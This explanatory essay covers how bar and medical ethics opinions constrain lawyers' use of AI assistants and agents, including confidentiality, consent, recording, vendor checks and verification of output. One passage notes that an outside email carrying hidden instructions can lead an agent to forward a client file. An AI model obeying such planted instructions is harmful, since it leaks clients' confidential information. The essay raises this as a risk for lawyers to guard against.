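# How professional ethics opinions on new tools could constrain deployed AI assistants

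## What a professional ethics opinion is and whom it binds

A professional ethics opinion is a committee's published interpretation of how a profession's existing conduct rules apply to a question they do not answer directly. In the United States, committees of lawyers and of physicians have written such opinions for decades, often in response to new tools such as email, outsourced document review and video consultations. Since 2023, bar associations, the professional bodies of lawyers, have issued opinions on artificial intelligence, first on systems that draft text and more recently on AI agents. These agents plan steps and act through other software with little human prompting, for example by sending email or filing documents.

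The committees write for licensees, meaning people such as lawyers and physicians whose regulator can limit or withdraw their right to practise. An AI assistant holds no licence, so an ethics opinion can influence its behaviour only through the licensee who buys the assistant, sets it up, checks its work and answers for the result.

### Licence, rules, complaint, discipline

State law reserves certain work, such as representing another person in court or prescribing drugs, for people with a licence, and the licence comes with conditions. For lawyers, the main conditions are rules of professional conduct, which the highest court adopts in most states. The states' rules largely follow the Model Rules of the American Bar Association (ABA), a voluntary national body that cannot license anyone. A Model Rule binds a lawyer only where a state has adopted a version of it.

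Enforcement usually starts with a complaint, often from a client. A disciplinary office investigates and may dismiss the matter, give a private warning, or bring charges that can end in a public reprimand, suspension or loss of the licence. The process exists to protect the public. A client who wants compensation generally has to bring a separate malpractice suit, which falls under different law.

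State and city bar committees write ethics opinions, as do a standing committee of the ABA and, in some states, a board attached to the court. A draft may need approval from several bodies. Robert (2026), in *Florida Bar takes aim at agentic AI in new proposed guidelines*, reported on 3 December that a proposed Florida opinion on AI agents still needed a vote by the bar's ethics review committee and then, probably in the spring, by its board of governors. Both bodies are part of the bar, and no court adopts a rule at the end of the process.

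### What an opinion is worth in a disciplinary case

The Minnesota Supreme Court addressed this question directly in *In Re Admonition Issued in Panel File No. 99-42* (2001). A client who had changed lawyers asked his former lawyer for a deposition transcript, the written record of sworn testimony, that he needed for a tax dispute. A nonlawyer "credit specialist" at the firm advised withholding it until the client paid the $445 it had cost, and the lawyer followed this advice. The client complained to the state's Lawyers Professional Responsibility Board. The lawyer received notice of the complaint on a Friday, and the firm sent the transcript the following Monday. The director of the discipline office still issued a private admonition, and a panel of the Board upheld it. The director relied on the Board's Opinion 13, about client files, and on Rule 5.3(c), which covers when a lawyer is responsible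 for a nonlawyer's conduct.

The court reversed. Rule 5.3(c) makes a lawyer responsible for someone else's breach of the rules, but the director had cited only a breach of an opinion. The justices held that only they can make conduct rules. They generally do so after public comment and hearings, whereas the Board chose its own subjects and often sought no comment. They ranked the Board's opinions with those of the state's attorney general. An opinion that interprets an existing rule without extending it deserves "careful consideration", but it does not bind the court, and discipline requires clear and convincing evidence that the lawyer broke a rule. In a footnote, they added as a reason for caution that two directors, in 1983 and 1989, had interpreted essentially the same words about client papers in opposite ways.

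The lawyer's victory was narrow. The director and the panel could have based the admonition on Rule 1.16(d), which covers handing over a departing client's papers, but neither did. The court did not decide whether keeping the transcript broke that rule. A disciplinary office can avoid the defect by charging the rule and citing the opinion as the accepted reading of it. Ignoring an advisory opinion is therefore still risky, because the opinion shows how the people likely to judge a lawyer's conduct understand the rule.

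At the time of the case, Opinion 1 of the Minnesota Lawyers Professional Responsibility Board, *The Legal Force and Effect of Opinions Issued by the State Board* (1972), warned that failure to comply with the Board's opinions "may subject the lawyer to discipline". The current text, last amended in 2006, omits that warning and cites the ruling. Other states have different rules. Under Georgia's bar rules, a formal advisory opinion binds lawyers if the state's supreme court has reviewed and approved it.

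ABA opinions are one step further removed from the licensed lawyer because they interpret model rules rather than a state's own rules. Even so, two months after the ABA published its opinion on generative AI, the director of Minnesota's lawyer discipline office recommended it to the state's lawyers (Humiston, 2024, *Ethics guidance for generative AI use*). A state body can also take up an ABA opinion formally. The list of active opinions in the Minnesota Lawyers Professional Responsibility Board's *Lawyers Professional Responsibility Board Opinions* includes one devoted to ABA Formal Opinion 502, on lawyers who represent themselves.

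Guidance can also become more authoritative over time. A comment, which is an official note printed beneath a rule to explain it, ranks between an opinion and a rule. Comments guide interpretation, but the text of the rule prevails if the two conflict. In August 2025, California's Supreme Court directed the State Bar to consider moving the principles of its 2023 practical guidance on AI into comments, and to consider AI agents while doing so. *Request for Approval and Publication of Updated 2026 Practical Guidance* (Mohebbi and Brewer, 2026) describes the resulting rewritten guidance, with a new section on agents, and draft comments to six rules, which the bar's ethics committee put out for public comment. The committee did not change the text of the rules, which only the Supreme Court can do.

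The same movement is slow at the national level. Papers for a July 2026 meeting of a Colorado Supreme Court (2026) committee reproduce ABA proposals to write the guidance of eight older formal opinions into comments. The opinions date from 2009 to 2022, so even the newest took four years to reach this stage. The ABA's policymaking body voted on some of these changes in August, and Law360's *ABA To Assess Aggressive BigLaw Campus Recruitment* mentions those on client confidentiality and on prosecutors. Each state then decides whether to adopt the changes.

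### The medical counterpart

Medicine has similar institutions, arranged differently. A state legislature passes a medical practice act, which creates a medical board. The board licenses physicians and disciplines them, often on broad grounds such as unprofessional conduct or care below the accepted standard. The American Medical Association (AMA), a voluntary body like the ABA, publishes a Code of Medical Ethics made up largely of opinions. The AMA can expel a member who breaches the Code, but it has no power over that person's licence, and many physicians never join.

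The AMA's Code has licensing consequences only where state law provides for them. Ohio's statute, for example, lists a violation of the Code among the grounds on which the state's medical board may act. The Federation of State Medical Boards, the boards' national association, drafts model policies, which each board may adopt, alter or ignore. A physician who wants to know what is binding therefore has to start with the state's statute and the board's own rules.

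### ABA Formal Opinion 512

Most American legal guidance on AI now starts from ABA Formal Opinion 512, "Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools", which the ABA's Standing Committee on Ethics and Professional Responsibility issued on 29 July 2024. Muchman (2024), a law professor who sits on the committee, says the opinion is meant to guide courts, lawyers and the public in applying the Model Rules. The fifteen-page opinion covers competence, confidentiality, communication with clients, supervision, honesty towards courts, and fees. It addresses tools that create new content, such as text, images or code, in response to a user's prompts. That definition fits a drafting assistant well but fits a system that also sends the draft less well, so lawyers who use AI agents have had to reason partly by analogy.

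The committee went through existing rules one at a time and relied on its own earlier opinions, using a 1993 opinion on billing for its discussion of fees and a 2008 opinion on outsourcing for the supervision of vendors. Its premise is that AI changes the setting in which lawyers owe their duties but not the duties themselves. The Alabama State Bar's *Artificial Intelligence Use* (2026), a formal opinion that cites Opinion 512, states that AI "does not create new ethical duties for lawyers".

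That is right about the rules themselves but more debatable in the details. For example, the ABA committee concluded that a lawyer needs a client's informed consent before entering the client's information into certain self-learning tools, and that a boilerplate clause is not enough. No Model Rule mentions such tools. Under the Minnesota court's test, this requirement is legitimate if it is a fair reading of the confidentiality rule, but oversteps if it amounts to a new rule. A lawyer charged with breaching the requirement could argue that it is a new rule.

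Muchman notes that the committee offered only general guidance because it expected to need updates as the tools developed. State and city bars have supplied much of the updating, but some addressed AI before the ABA's Opinion 512. California issued its first guidance in November 2023, and Florida issued its first AI opinion in January 2024.

The later documents are either narrower or much longer. In February 2026 the Oregon State Bar considered only AI agents that talk to prospective clients for law firms. According to NWSidebar's *New Oregon State Bar Opinion on Using AI Agents for Client Intake* (2026), the bar's answer to whether lawyers may use them was "Yes, qualified". The New York City Bar Association's *Formal Opinion 2026-2* (2026) covers AI that records and summarises lawyers' conversations with people who are not their clients. The New York State Bar Association's *Legal Ethics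 Guidelines for Lawyers’ Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which the association's House of Delegates approved on 31 October, is 96 pages long. It has a separate guideline on "Agentic AI and Systems Authorized to Act", grouped with those on supervising people and vendors.

Guidance therefore differs from state to state, and a firm with offices in several states has to read much of it. A New York City Bar committee has objected to this. Law360's *NYC Bar Committee Calls For Nationwide AI Rules Framework* reports the committee's proposal to build a national framework into the Model Rules, which the states would still have to adopt.

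### From the opinion to the tool

An ethics opinion of any length affects software indirectly. A committee publishes the opinion, and a licensee reads it, or hears of it from an employer or insurer, and chooses a tool and its settings accordingly. Those choices shape what the tool does, which helps or harms a client.

The guidance also addresses how AI systems should behave by placing the obligation on attorneys. California's 2026 text, which Mohebbi and Brewer attach to their report, includes the instruction that attorneys "must not deploy agentic systems in a manner that allows" those systems to file pleadings or give legal advice without meaningful attorney supervision and review.

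An opinion can fail to constrain an AI agent at every step. The lawyer may never read the opinion, or may read it but misunderstand the settings. The provider, the company that makes the AI system available, may not offer the control that the opinion relies on. The agent may do something that the settings should have prevented. But providers also face commercial pressure to support compliance. Cathy Gellis argues in Techdirt's *Not Ready For Prime Time* (2026) that vendors who want lawyers as customers must design products that lawyers can use without breaking their rules. The strength of that pressure must depend on how many buyers insist, and a large firm negotiating a contract can insist more effectively than a sole practitioner with a monthly subscription.

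### A file sent to the wrong person

Suppose a lawyer who practices alone is handling a divorce. She gives an AI agent access to her mailbox and documents and tells it to send her client's financial file to the client's accountant, Daniel. The agent picks the wrong Daniel from the address book and sends the file to the husband's lawyer before she sees the message.

If a lawyer's AI agent emails client information to the wrong address, the lawyer is responsible. Model Rule 1.6(c) requires her to make "reasonable efforts to prevent the inadvertent or unauthorized disclosure" of information about the representation. That standard concerns her precautions, so the misdirected email alone does not prove a violation. A disciplinary office would want to know whether she understood that the agent could send mail unprompted, and whether she could have set an approval gate, a point at which the agent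 must stop until a named human allows the next action. Switching off such a gate to save time would leave her in a poor position. She might have broken no rule if she had tested the agent carefully and it failed in a way nobody had reason to expect.

This can be reconciled with the California guidance, under which the attorney "remains fully responsible" for AI outputs, if responsibility means that she cannot pass the question on to the agent. Responsibility in this sense does not make every error misconduct.

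She also has duties after the mistake. In a 2018 opinion, one of the eight the ABA proposed to write into comments, its ethics committee concluded that a lawyer must tell a current client about a material error. Under the draft comment in the Colorado Supreme Court papers, an error is probably material if a disinterested lawyer would expect it to cause, among other things, financial loss or a material disadvantage to the client's legal position. Disclosing a spouse's finances to the other side could well qualify. The husband's lawyer has a duty too. Under Model Rule 4.4(b), a lawyer who receives a document and should realise it was sent by mistake must promptly notify the sender.

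The agent has no such duties. The rules define misconduct as something a lawyer does, and the sanctions apply to a licence, which software does not have. Human assistants are in much the same position. In the Minnesota case, the credit specialist recommended keeping the transcript, but the lawyer received the admonition.

The lawyer's conduct rules do not bind the provider either, for the same reason. It is a company without a law licence, and supplying a tool to a lawyer does not make it subject to those rules. Even organisations much closer to legal work are not subject to them. When the Colorado committee was redrafting a rule for free legal clinics, members objected to wording that referred to obligations of a clinic's "sponsoring program", because the rules do not apply directly to such programs. The divorce client may have a claim against the provider under contract, product liability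 or consumer protection law, but she, not the disciplinary office, would have to bring it in court.

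## Client confidentiality, from email to AI agents

The divorce client's financial file falls under Model Rule 1.6, the main American rule on confidentiality. The rule protects all "information relating to the representation of a client", wherever the lawyer got it. Privilege, the rule of evidence that keeps certain communications out of court, is much narrower. For example, a bank statement sent to the lawyer by the client's bank is confidential even if it isn't privileged.

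Under Rule 1.6(a), a lawyer may reveal client information only if the client gives informed consent, the work implicitly authorizes the disclosure, or a listed exception applies. Almost every tool a lawyer uses shares client information with a third party, such as a telephone company, a storage firm or an AI provider. Ethics committees have therefore had to decide when using a tool counts as revealing that information, and what a lawyer must do beforehand.

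### Email and the expectation of privacy

In 1995, South Carolina's ethics committee concluded that a lawyer who sent client information by unencrypted email without the client's express waiver might violate Rule 1.6. According to FindLaw's *Most Recent Opinions Allow Lawyers to Send Client Confidences by E-Mail*, the committee soon changed its view and decided that lawyers could reasonably regard such messages as confidential, especially because federal law prohibited interception. It still urged lawyers to discuss with clients whether sensitive information needed encryption.

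ABA Formal Opinion 99-413, of March 1999, came near the end of a long series of state opinions on email. Colorado Legal Ethics (2017) attributes its importance to the ABA having written the Model Rules rather than to its conclusion, which many states had already reached. The ABA committee generally allowed unencrypted email because, as the ABA's *Formal Opinion 11-459* restates the holding, the medium "affords a reasonable expectation of privacy from a technological and legal standpoint". The committee also cautioned lawyers to consult their clients about highly sensitive information and follow their instructions. The Massachusetts Bar Association's *Opinion No. 00-1* (2000) reached the same conclusion. Its committee accepted that email carried a "small, but genuine risk of interception", but did not think that the possibility of someone breaking federal law made the expectation of privacy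 unreasonable.

This test produced one answer for a whole medium, so a lawyer who had read the opinion could use email for most matters without considering the question again. The test mainly concerned eavesdroppers and had little to do with what the company carrying the message might do with it or who else could open the mailbox.

The second gap mattered by 2011, when the American Bar Association committee considered a client who emails a lawyer from a work account about a dispute with the employer. Email was still an approved medium, but the employer may be able to read those messages, so the lawyer ordinarily has to warn the client.

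### Reasonable efforts under Rule 1.6(c)

An online storage company holds a lawyer's files for years, and its staff may be able to open them. Oregon's Formal Opinion 2011-188 allowed lawyers to store client files this way if they took reasonable steps to ensure the company protected them. Those steps could include an agreement that the company would keep the files confidential and report unauthorised access. Lawyers also had to review the arrangement as technology changed.

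Washington's committee gave similar advice in 2012. The Washington State Bar Association's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Tools in Law Practice* (2025) summarises that advice and applies it to AI. Lawyers should compare a vendor's contractual promises with industry practice, look at its record of keeping them, and find out how it handles the information. Those who cannot judge the technical points should get help. In a 2009 opinion quoted by the law firm Shook, Hardy & Bacon, Arizona's bar had similarly advised lawyers to "recognize their own competence limitations regarding computer security measures".

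In 2012 the ABA added paragraph (c) to Rule 1.6, the "reasonable efforts" requirement that would apply to the misdirected divorce file. It covers "unauthorized access to" client information as well as disclosure. Comment 18 gives five factors for judging a lawyer's efforts: how sensitive the information is, how likely disclosure is without further safeguards, how much those safeguards cost, how difficult they are to put in place, and how far they would interfere with representing clients. A client can require stronger measures or give informed consent to weaker ones.

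The ABA committee returned to email in May 2017, in Formal Opinion 477R, after the threat had changed. Ries (2019), in *Safeguarding Client Data*, quotes a 2014 New York opinion warning that "cybercriminals have begun to target lawyers" for information such as trade secrets. The ABA committee still accepted unencrypted email for routine messages, but, as the ABA Journal's *Lawyers must secure client communications from cyber breaches* explains, it held that what counts as reasonable efforts depends on the facts. It told lawyers to use the factors in Comment 18 and to take practical steps that include understanding the threat, knowing how client information travels and where it is stored, choosing security measures to suit the message, training staff and vetting vendors. An email that sets a meeting time needs little protection, but one containing the unpublished design of a client whom hackers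 have already attacked may need encryption, or the design may have to stay off email.

Comment 19 retains the 1999 test, under which a lawyer normally needs no special security measures if the method of communication provides a reasonable expectation of privacy. But lawyers now have to assess each use of a tool, so they seldom get a firm answer in advance. Two careful lawyers can reach different conclusions about the same product without either breaking the rule, and a vendor cannot obtain one approval that covers every customer.

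### Training on client information, and consent to it

Unlike a telephone company, an AI provider may have a use for the content a lawyer sends through its service. It may keep prompts and uploaded documents, allow its staff to read some of them, and train later models on them. A model can sometimes reproduce text from its training data, so a client's secret could in principle appear in an answer to another user.

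The Washington State Bar Association committee distinguishes consumer products from those sold to law firms and other businesses under contracts that promise confidentiality. In its example, a criminal defence lawyer named Frank pastes his client's name, case strategy and plea negotiations into a public chatbot to draft a memo. The committee also recalls a New York lawyer who revealed more and more detail about his client in his prompts, although the product carried a warning that it would not keep data confidential. A federal court sanctioned him for filing a brief with invented cases, not for the disclosure.

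Storage is a separate risk from training. A setting that stops a provider from training on a conversation may still leave it on the provider's servers, where an employee, a hacker or a court can reach it. In 2025, a federal court hearing copyright suits against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted. Some months later, the court lifted the obligation to keep preserving new ones. The order did not cover enterprise customers, but ordinary users who had relied on the deletion policy could not stop their conversations from being kept.

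ABA Formal Opinion 512 deals mainly with training. It requires informed consent for "self-learning" tools, which continue to learn from what their users enter, because their output could later disclose a client's information to someone else. The requirement makes most sense under Rule 1.6(a), because a lawyer who types a secret into a tool that reuses its inputs has handed it over deliberately, whereas paragraph (c) is about precautions against accidents and intruders. The Washington committee notes that a lawyer can violate Rule 1.6 without meaning to reveal anything, if the lawyer intended the act that revealed the information.

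Boilerplate consent is not enough because the Model Rules define informed consent as agreement to a course of action after the lawyer has adequately explained its material risks and the reasonable alternatives. For a self-learning tool, according to the ABA committee, the client needs the lawyer's best judgement about why to use it, what kinds of information will go in, how others might use that information against the client, and what the client gains. A sentence in an engagement letter authorising "the use of AI" covers none of this. The client also signs the letter at the start of the engagement, often before anyone knows which documents will go into which tool.

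The consent requirement is hard to meet in practice because the lawyer has to explain how likely it is that later users will see the client's information, and hardly anyone outside the provider can estimate that. A lawyer who takes the requirement seriously will usually avoid the problem by buying a tool that does not learn from customers' inputs. The rule then mostly affects which tools lawyers buy, which may be more useful to clients than being asked for consent.

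Other committees require consent in different circumstances. *Legal ethics in the AI era* (Black, 2024) describes the New York City Bar's 2024 opinion, which separates closed systems from tools that share inputs with third parties. Under the State Bar of California's broader *Practical Guidance for the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a lawyer needs informed consent before entering confidential information into any AI product that may present material risks to confidentiality or security. A product that stores inputs carelessly would therefore require consent in California, even if it never trains on them. In Washington, the sensitivity of the information may be enough to require consent, even with a commercial tool.

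### Leaks between clients

The ABA committee saw a danger even in a self-learning tool that only one firm uses. If a lawyer enters information about one client, the tool could later include it in an answer to a colleague working for another client. The colleague may not recognise the information as another client's and may send it to their own client or file it in court.

An AI agent can cause the same leak without any training. Suppose a firm lets an agent search its whole document store, and a lawyer asks for a draft settlement letter. The agent finds a helpful paragraph in a different client's file and copies its figures into the draft. This leak can happen even when the provider keeps its promise not to train on the firm's data. The California guidance warns that a badly configured agent may disclose information "across different matters" and expose privileged material.

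The Oregon State Bar's *Chatbots and AI Agent Communications* (2026), its February opinion on client intake, contains the most specific demands. Before using a chatbot, Oregon lawyers must confirm that information passing through it or stored by it is reasonably secure. This "may include" making sure that:

- the system always uses encryption;
- client information stays out of training, and apart from training information;
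- the system isolates each client's information from the others';
- no unauthorised person or system, including another chatbot, can obtain it.

The words "may include" make these measures examples of reasonable security rather than a minimum for every product. An Oregon lawyer could still defend using a tool that lacked one of them if disclosing the information would do little harm.

The third item would be hard to give up for intake. Both spouses in a divorce might describe their troubles through the same firm's website on the same evening. Under Rule 1.18, the firm owes each of them confidentiality even if it never takes the case, and what it learns from one may prevent it from representing the other. The Oregon committee therefore wants lawyers to promptly add such people to the system they use to check for conflicts of interest.

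### Companies behind the vendor

An assistant that a law firm buys from one company may send the firm's prompts to a second company's model, running on a third company's servers. The Oregon State Bar committee points out that client information may reach these companies in ways "beyond what is stated in the policies" of the vendor. It says lawyers should therefore also enquire about the underlying products and their makers.

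This is a lot to ask of a small practice. The lawyer needs to know which companies receive the data, whether the vendor's promise not to train on it binds all of them, and how long each keeps a copy. The answers can change after the purchase, since a vendor can replace the underlying model without changing the interface. The Oregon committee expects lawyers to repeat their evaluation periodically, and the California guidance calls for reassessment as systems change, but neither sets an interval. If the contract required the vendor to announce new subcontractors, the lawyer would know when to look again.

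### Standing access to mailboxes and files

A lawyer chooses what to paste into an ordinary chatbot, but an agent with access to a mailbox makes many of those choices itself for as long as it has access. In an everyday example from Florida's proposed opinion, reported by Robert, an agent asked to manage a lawyer's calendar might read the lawyer's email, record and transcribe meetings, notify invitees and propose agendas. The lawyer may not have thought about confidentiality when asking for help with a calendar.

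The State Bar of California guidance requires lawyers to "carefully evaluate and limit the scope" of an agent's access to systems such as email, client files and calendars, and to ensure appropriate monitoring and access controls. They must not let an agent send client information externally on its own "without appropriate safeguards and human review". This rule covers automated messages, court filings and data transfers. Requiring approval for outgoing email would have given the divorce lawyer a chance to notice the wrong Daniel. The Oregon committee's advice is milder. Because an agent may write and send an email unprompted, the committee says "it would be prudent" to require a lawyer's approval for its autonomous actions.

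California's wording is hard to apply to agents that run on a provider's servers, as most do. Such an agent transfers client information out of the firm hundreds of times a day when it reads a mailbox, and nobody could review each transfer. The sensible reading is that a provider the lawyer has properly vetted counts as inside the firm's boundary, and that human review applies when information goes beyond it. The guidance does not make this explicit, and a cautious lawyer might want it to.

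Information can also cross that boundary without anyone writing a message. An agent that looks up a medical condition on the open web may include the client's name in the search. An outsider can send an email with hidden instructions, and the agent may treat them as the lawyer's and forward a file. The California guidance mentions neither case, although "data transfers" is broad enough to cover both. Human review helps only if the reviewer sees the search or attachment before it is sent and recognises the problem. Restricting which files the agent can open is more dependable here, because it prevents the agent from leaking the others.

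### Recording and transcription

An AI notetaker creates new client information, usually a recording of the call, a transcript with the speakers' names, and a summary. Video-call services increasingly include a notetaker as a default feature. New York law allows one participant to record a conversation without telling the others, but the New York City Bar's Formal Opinion 2025-6, issued in December 2025, holds lawyers to a stricter standard. Ezel's *NYC Bar Formal Opinion 2025-6*, a vendor's summary, explains that a lawyer must notify the client and obtain consent whenever an AI system records their call.

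The committee based this requirement on the rule against deception and the duty of loyalty. It followed its 2003 opinion on secret taping, where it had reasoned that people speak differently when they know they are being recorded word for word. A lawyer cannot avoid the requirement by arguing that an AI summary resembles handwritten notes, or by deleting the audio after transcription.

On Ezel's reading, a lawyer who records routinely can obtain consent through a provision in the engagement letter. The ABA rejected boilerplate consent, but the two committees were considering different risks. Most clients understand what it means to record a call, and a lawyer can tell them in one clear sentence that it will happen. That sentence doesn't cover what might follow if the provider trains its model on the recording, so a lawyer whose notetaker is used for both recording and training would also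 need to give the fuller explanation.

Even with consent, lawyers have to consider what happens to the recording afterwards, which the committee treated as central. This includes where the provider stores it and for how long, whether an opponent could demand it in litigation, whether the provider trains on it, and whether the user can delete it. A recording may help a client prove that they acted on legal advice, but it also preserves every careless remark.

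Recording a conversation may do harm even if nothing leaks. 2Civility, the website of the Illinois Supreme Court's professionalism commission, warns that lawyers may be less willing to think aloud or admit weaknesses in a case while software is recording, and that clients may leave out sensitive details. A client's consent does not solve this, since a client can agree to the recording and still hold back.

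Lawyers have less control when the client brings the notetaker. According to Ezel, the New York committee offered three partial remedies. The lawyer can ask the client not to record. The engagement letter can provide that the client's AI record is not conclusive against the lawyer unless the client promptly shares it for checking. The lawyer can also warn the client about the risks to confidentiality and privilege. None of these gives the lawyer control over the tool's storage or security.

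The New York City Bar Association's August 2026 opinion covers calls with witnesses, opposing lawyers and other non-clients. Lawyers may use AI to record these calls too if they have permission, but Law360's *NYCBA Cautions Against Recording Nonclient Calls* paraphrases the opinion's caution as "just because they can doesn't mean they should". The proposed Florida opinion would have lawyers tell clients when an agent is recording their conversations. For a calendar agent like the one in its example, the lawyer would have to arrange that notice before the agent joins the call.

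Binding law also applies here. Transcription tools may identify speakers by their voiceprints, which are records of how their voices sound, and several states regulate voiceprints. The Law for Lawyers Today's *Is Your AI Meeting Assistant an Ethics Violation Waiting to Happen* (2026) describes a December 2025 class action under the Illinois law, which requires written notice and consent before anyone collects a voiceprint. The law covers companies as well as lawyers, and the people whose voices they record can sue.

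### Checking a vendor's promises

Lawyers can read a vendor's contract but can rarely see what happens on the vendor's servers. Under the State Bar of California guidance, reasonable efforts "require more than reliance on generalized marketing assurances". The guidance suggests reading the terms of use, privacy policies and technical documents, and in some circumstances consulting a security expert. In Washington, the contract's terms have to satisfy Rule 1.6, so a lawyer must do more than note that it contains a confidentiality clause. Wisconsin Lawyer's *Closed Source, Open Liability* (2026) recommends careful evaluation of vendors' contracts, along with a firm's own safeguards.

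A lawyer can test some of a provider's promises with invented data. She might create two fictitious clients, ask the agent about one while working on the other's matter, and see whether it reveals anything. She might also tell it to email a document to an outside address and check that it stops for approval. She can't learn from such tests whether the provider trains on her prompts or which of its employees can read them. An independent auditor's report is better evidence than a sales page, but only for the controls and period it covers.

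If a lawyer makes sensible enquiries and the vendor lies, she has probably complied with Rule 1.6(c), even though her client's secrets are just as exposed as if she had never asked. This is fair to the lawyer, who cannot inspect a data centre, but it makes the duty much more effective at regulating the quality of her enquiries than the vendor's conduct.

The earlier opinions probably had uneven effects on products. The email opinions gave providers no reason to add encryption, because they generally allowed lawyers to send unencrypted messages. The storage opinions were more demanding, and the protections they advised lawyers to look for did become available. In 2025 the Washington State Bar Association committee described confidentiality assurances as common among commercial communication and storage providers, and as a feature of AI tools tailored to law practice. But banks, hospitals and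 other companies wanted similar assurances, so the spread of these assurances does not show how much lawyers contributed. Whether products keep information from different client matters separate would be a better test of the profession's influence, since fewer other customers need that.

Much of the advice instead tells lawyers to adapt to the product. In a 2021 opinion on virtual practice, the ABA committee recommended that lawyers turn off the listening function of smart speakers when they use them in their work. The New York City committee similarly expects lawyers to know how to turn off default recording in video calls. Lawyers can follow such advice only if the vendor lets them turn these features off.

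## Technological competence and the duty to check AI output

Lawyers can turn off a default recording feature only if they know it exists. Model Rule 1.1 makes that kind of knowledge part of competent representation, which requires the "legal knowledge, skill, thoroughness and preparation reasonably necessary for the representation". The rule does not mention technology, but since 2012 its Comment 8 has included "the benefits and risks associated with relevant technology" among the changes in legal practice that lawyers should keep up with.

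Lawyers need only a baseline understanding of the tools they use and reasonable skill with them. The Washington State Bar Association committee quotes a writer on legal technology who says competence "does not mean perfection, expertise, or paranoia" and does not require lawyers to be early adopters. The committee also expects lawyers to judge whether a tool suits the task, which may involve asking how its maker trained it.

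In the committee's example, a junior associate named Amanda has more documents than she has time to handle. She puts client information into a newly released research tool without investigating it, accepts the cases it finds, lightly edits the motion it drafts, and tells the partner only that she used advanced AI technology. The committee faults her for not understanding the tool's limits and for not applying her own judgement to its output. She would have had to check the cases even if she had been an expert on the tool.

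### Knowing the tool and judging its output

The State Bar of California guidance treats technological competence and checking AI output as related duties. Before using an AI system for legal work, a lawyer must reasonably understand its capabilities, data sources, limitations, risks and benefits. With an agent, this includes knowing when it may act without a prompt and which data it can open. The lawyer must then use independent professional judgement to review, verify and correct the system's output.

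That judgement covers more than catching invented cases. The California committee also wants lawyers to keep control of strategy, and warns that agents may prioritise issues and choose the order of legal steps by themselves. If an agent reads a case file, picks three arguments and drafts a brief on them, no lawyer has decided which arguments to drop, even if every citation is correct.

A lawyer's understanding of a system also goes out of date. Competence therefore includes the reassessment that California requires as systems change, and lawyers must repeat it when they give a system a new kind of legal task. The guidance does not cover how a lawyer would notice an update. One simple method would be to keep a set of legal questions with known answers and run them through the tool about once a month.

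Some of the information lawyers are supposed to have may not exist. Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, examined the AI rules and guidelines of New York, where he works for the state courts. He argues that to decide how much to rely on a tool, a lawyer needs to know how often it fails at the task, how serious the failures are, and how likely someone is to catch them. Researchers have measured only the first of these, and only for particular tools at particular times. The state bar's AI committee acknowledged the lack of independent benchmarks but still told lawyers to vet tools for "reliability, accuracy, and security". Without benchmarks, lawyers can still learn some useful things, such as whether a tool searches a database of real cases before it cites one, but not how often it makes errors on their own kind of work.

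### How much checking is enough

Under ABA Opinion 512, how much a lawyer should review AI output depends on the tool and the task. For example, a lawyer who uses AI to summarise many long contracts need not read them all if she has already tested the tool by comparing its summaries of a smaller set with the contracts themselves and found the summaries accurate. A tool made for legal practice, or for a discrete task such as generating ideas, "may require less independent verification or review", particularly if the lawyer's experience with it gives her a reasonable basis for relying on it.

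The Mississippi Bar's *Ethics Opinion No. 267* (2024) adopts this passage word for word and gives the best argument for it, which is that if lawyers had to repeat all of a tool's work by other methods, there would be "no point in using those tools in the first place". The opinion compares the tool to a junior colleague, whose work a lawyer checks without redoing it, and recommends "trust but verify". A flexible standard also lets lawyers focus their checking on work where mistakes would do harm, and spend less time on something like a list of possible questions for a witness, which is useful even if half the questions are bad.

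The National Law Review's *American Bar Association and Mississippi Bar Are Giving Lawyers Flawed AI Guidance* (2026) criticizes this reasoning. Its example is a lawyer who has used a legal research product for some time and has never seen it invent a case. Under the ABA's text, that experience may justify less checking, and an invented case may then end up in a brief. Past experience is weak evidence because vendors keep changing their models and settings, and the ABA committee itself called the technology "a rapidly moving target". The example is a little unfair to the committee, which separately tells lawyers to review citations before filing when it discusses honesty towards courts. But much legal work never reaches a court, and the objection applies fully to that work.

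The article also criticises the contract example for not specifying how representative the test set must be or how much a missed clause would matter. Sample size is another weakness. Suppose a lawyer checks 20 summaries and finds no mistakes. A tool that gets 14% of summaries wrong would still pass this check about one time in twenty (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05). To rule out an error rate above 1% with the same confidence, she would need about 300 summaries without a mistake. She can at least avoid the problem of changing software by randomly sampling the finished summaries instead of testing the tool beforehand.

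California's committee is stricter. Its guidance makes lawyers responsible for "reviewing and approving all outputs, decisions, advice, and filings", with more oversight for more autonomous systems. One argument for this position is that an AI system's wrong answers often look just like its right ones. John, Singh and Panachakel (2026), in *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, tested chatbots on Indian law and found a high-confidence error rate of 6.7% for ChatGPT and 31.7% for Meta AI, whose average stated confidence was 9.1 out of 10. A lawyer who reviews only the answers that seem doubtful will miss these errors. A duty to review everything is also easier to apply after the fact than one that depends on how much good experience a lawyer had with a product.

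Stephens (2026), in *California's proposed AI ethics rules have a blind spot for agentic AI*, argues in the Daily Journal that a duty to check AI output fits agents badly. Stephens, who works for Steno, a company that sells services to lawyers, criticizes the draft comment to California's Rule 1.1, which would make lawyers independently review and verify "any output" they use in representing a client. A lawyer might tell an agent to find the gaps in an opponent's brief, research counterarguments and draft a response, and the agent would make many decisions in the process. If "output" means only the final draft, the lawyer may miss a mistake made in an earlier step. If it covers every step, the lawyer has to retrace the work by hand and the agent saves no time. Stephens expects that some lawyers would then ignore the rule.

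He concedes that "output" most naturally means the final product, so the draft comment probably does not require an audit of every step. But the word "decisions" in the guidance gives the stricter reading some support, and his worry about hidden mistakes is justified. Williams distinguishes errors that are present in a document, such as an invented case or a misquoted ruling, from omissions, such as a controlling decision that the tool never found. A lawyer cannot discover the missing decision by reading the draft, however carefully, so she has to research the point herself.

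That is still much less work than retracing everything an agent did. A lawyer could check each statement in the final draft, run her own search for controlling authority, and review the agent's record of what it searched for and rejected. California's committee could say that these checks are enough, which would answer most of Stephens's complaint.

### The odds in a brief with 40 citations

Even a small error rate matters when a document contains many citations. If an AI tool drafts a brief with 40 citations, and each independently has a 1% chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false is 1 − 0.99^40, or about 33%.

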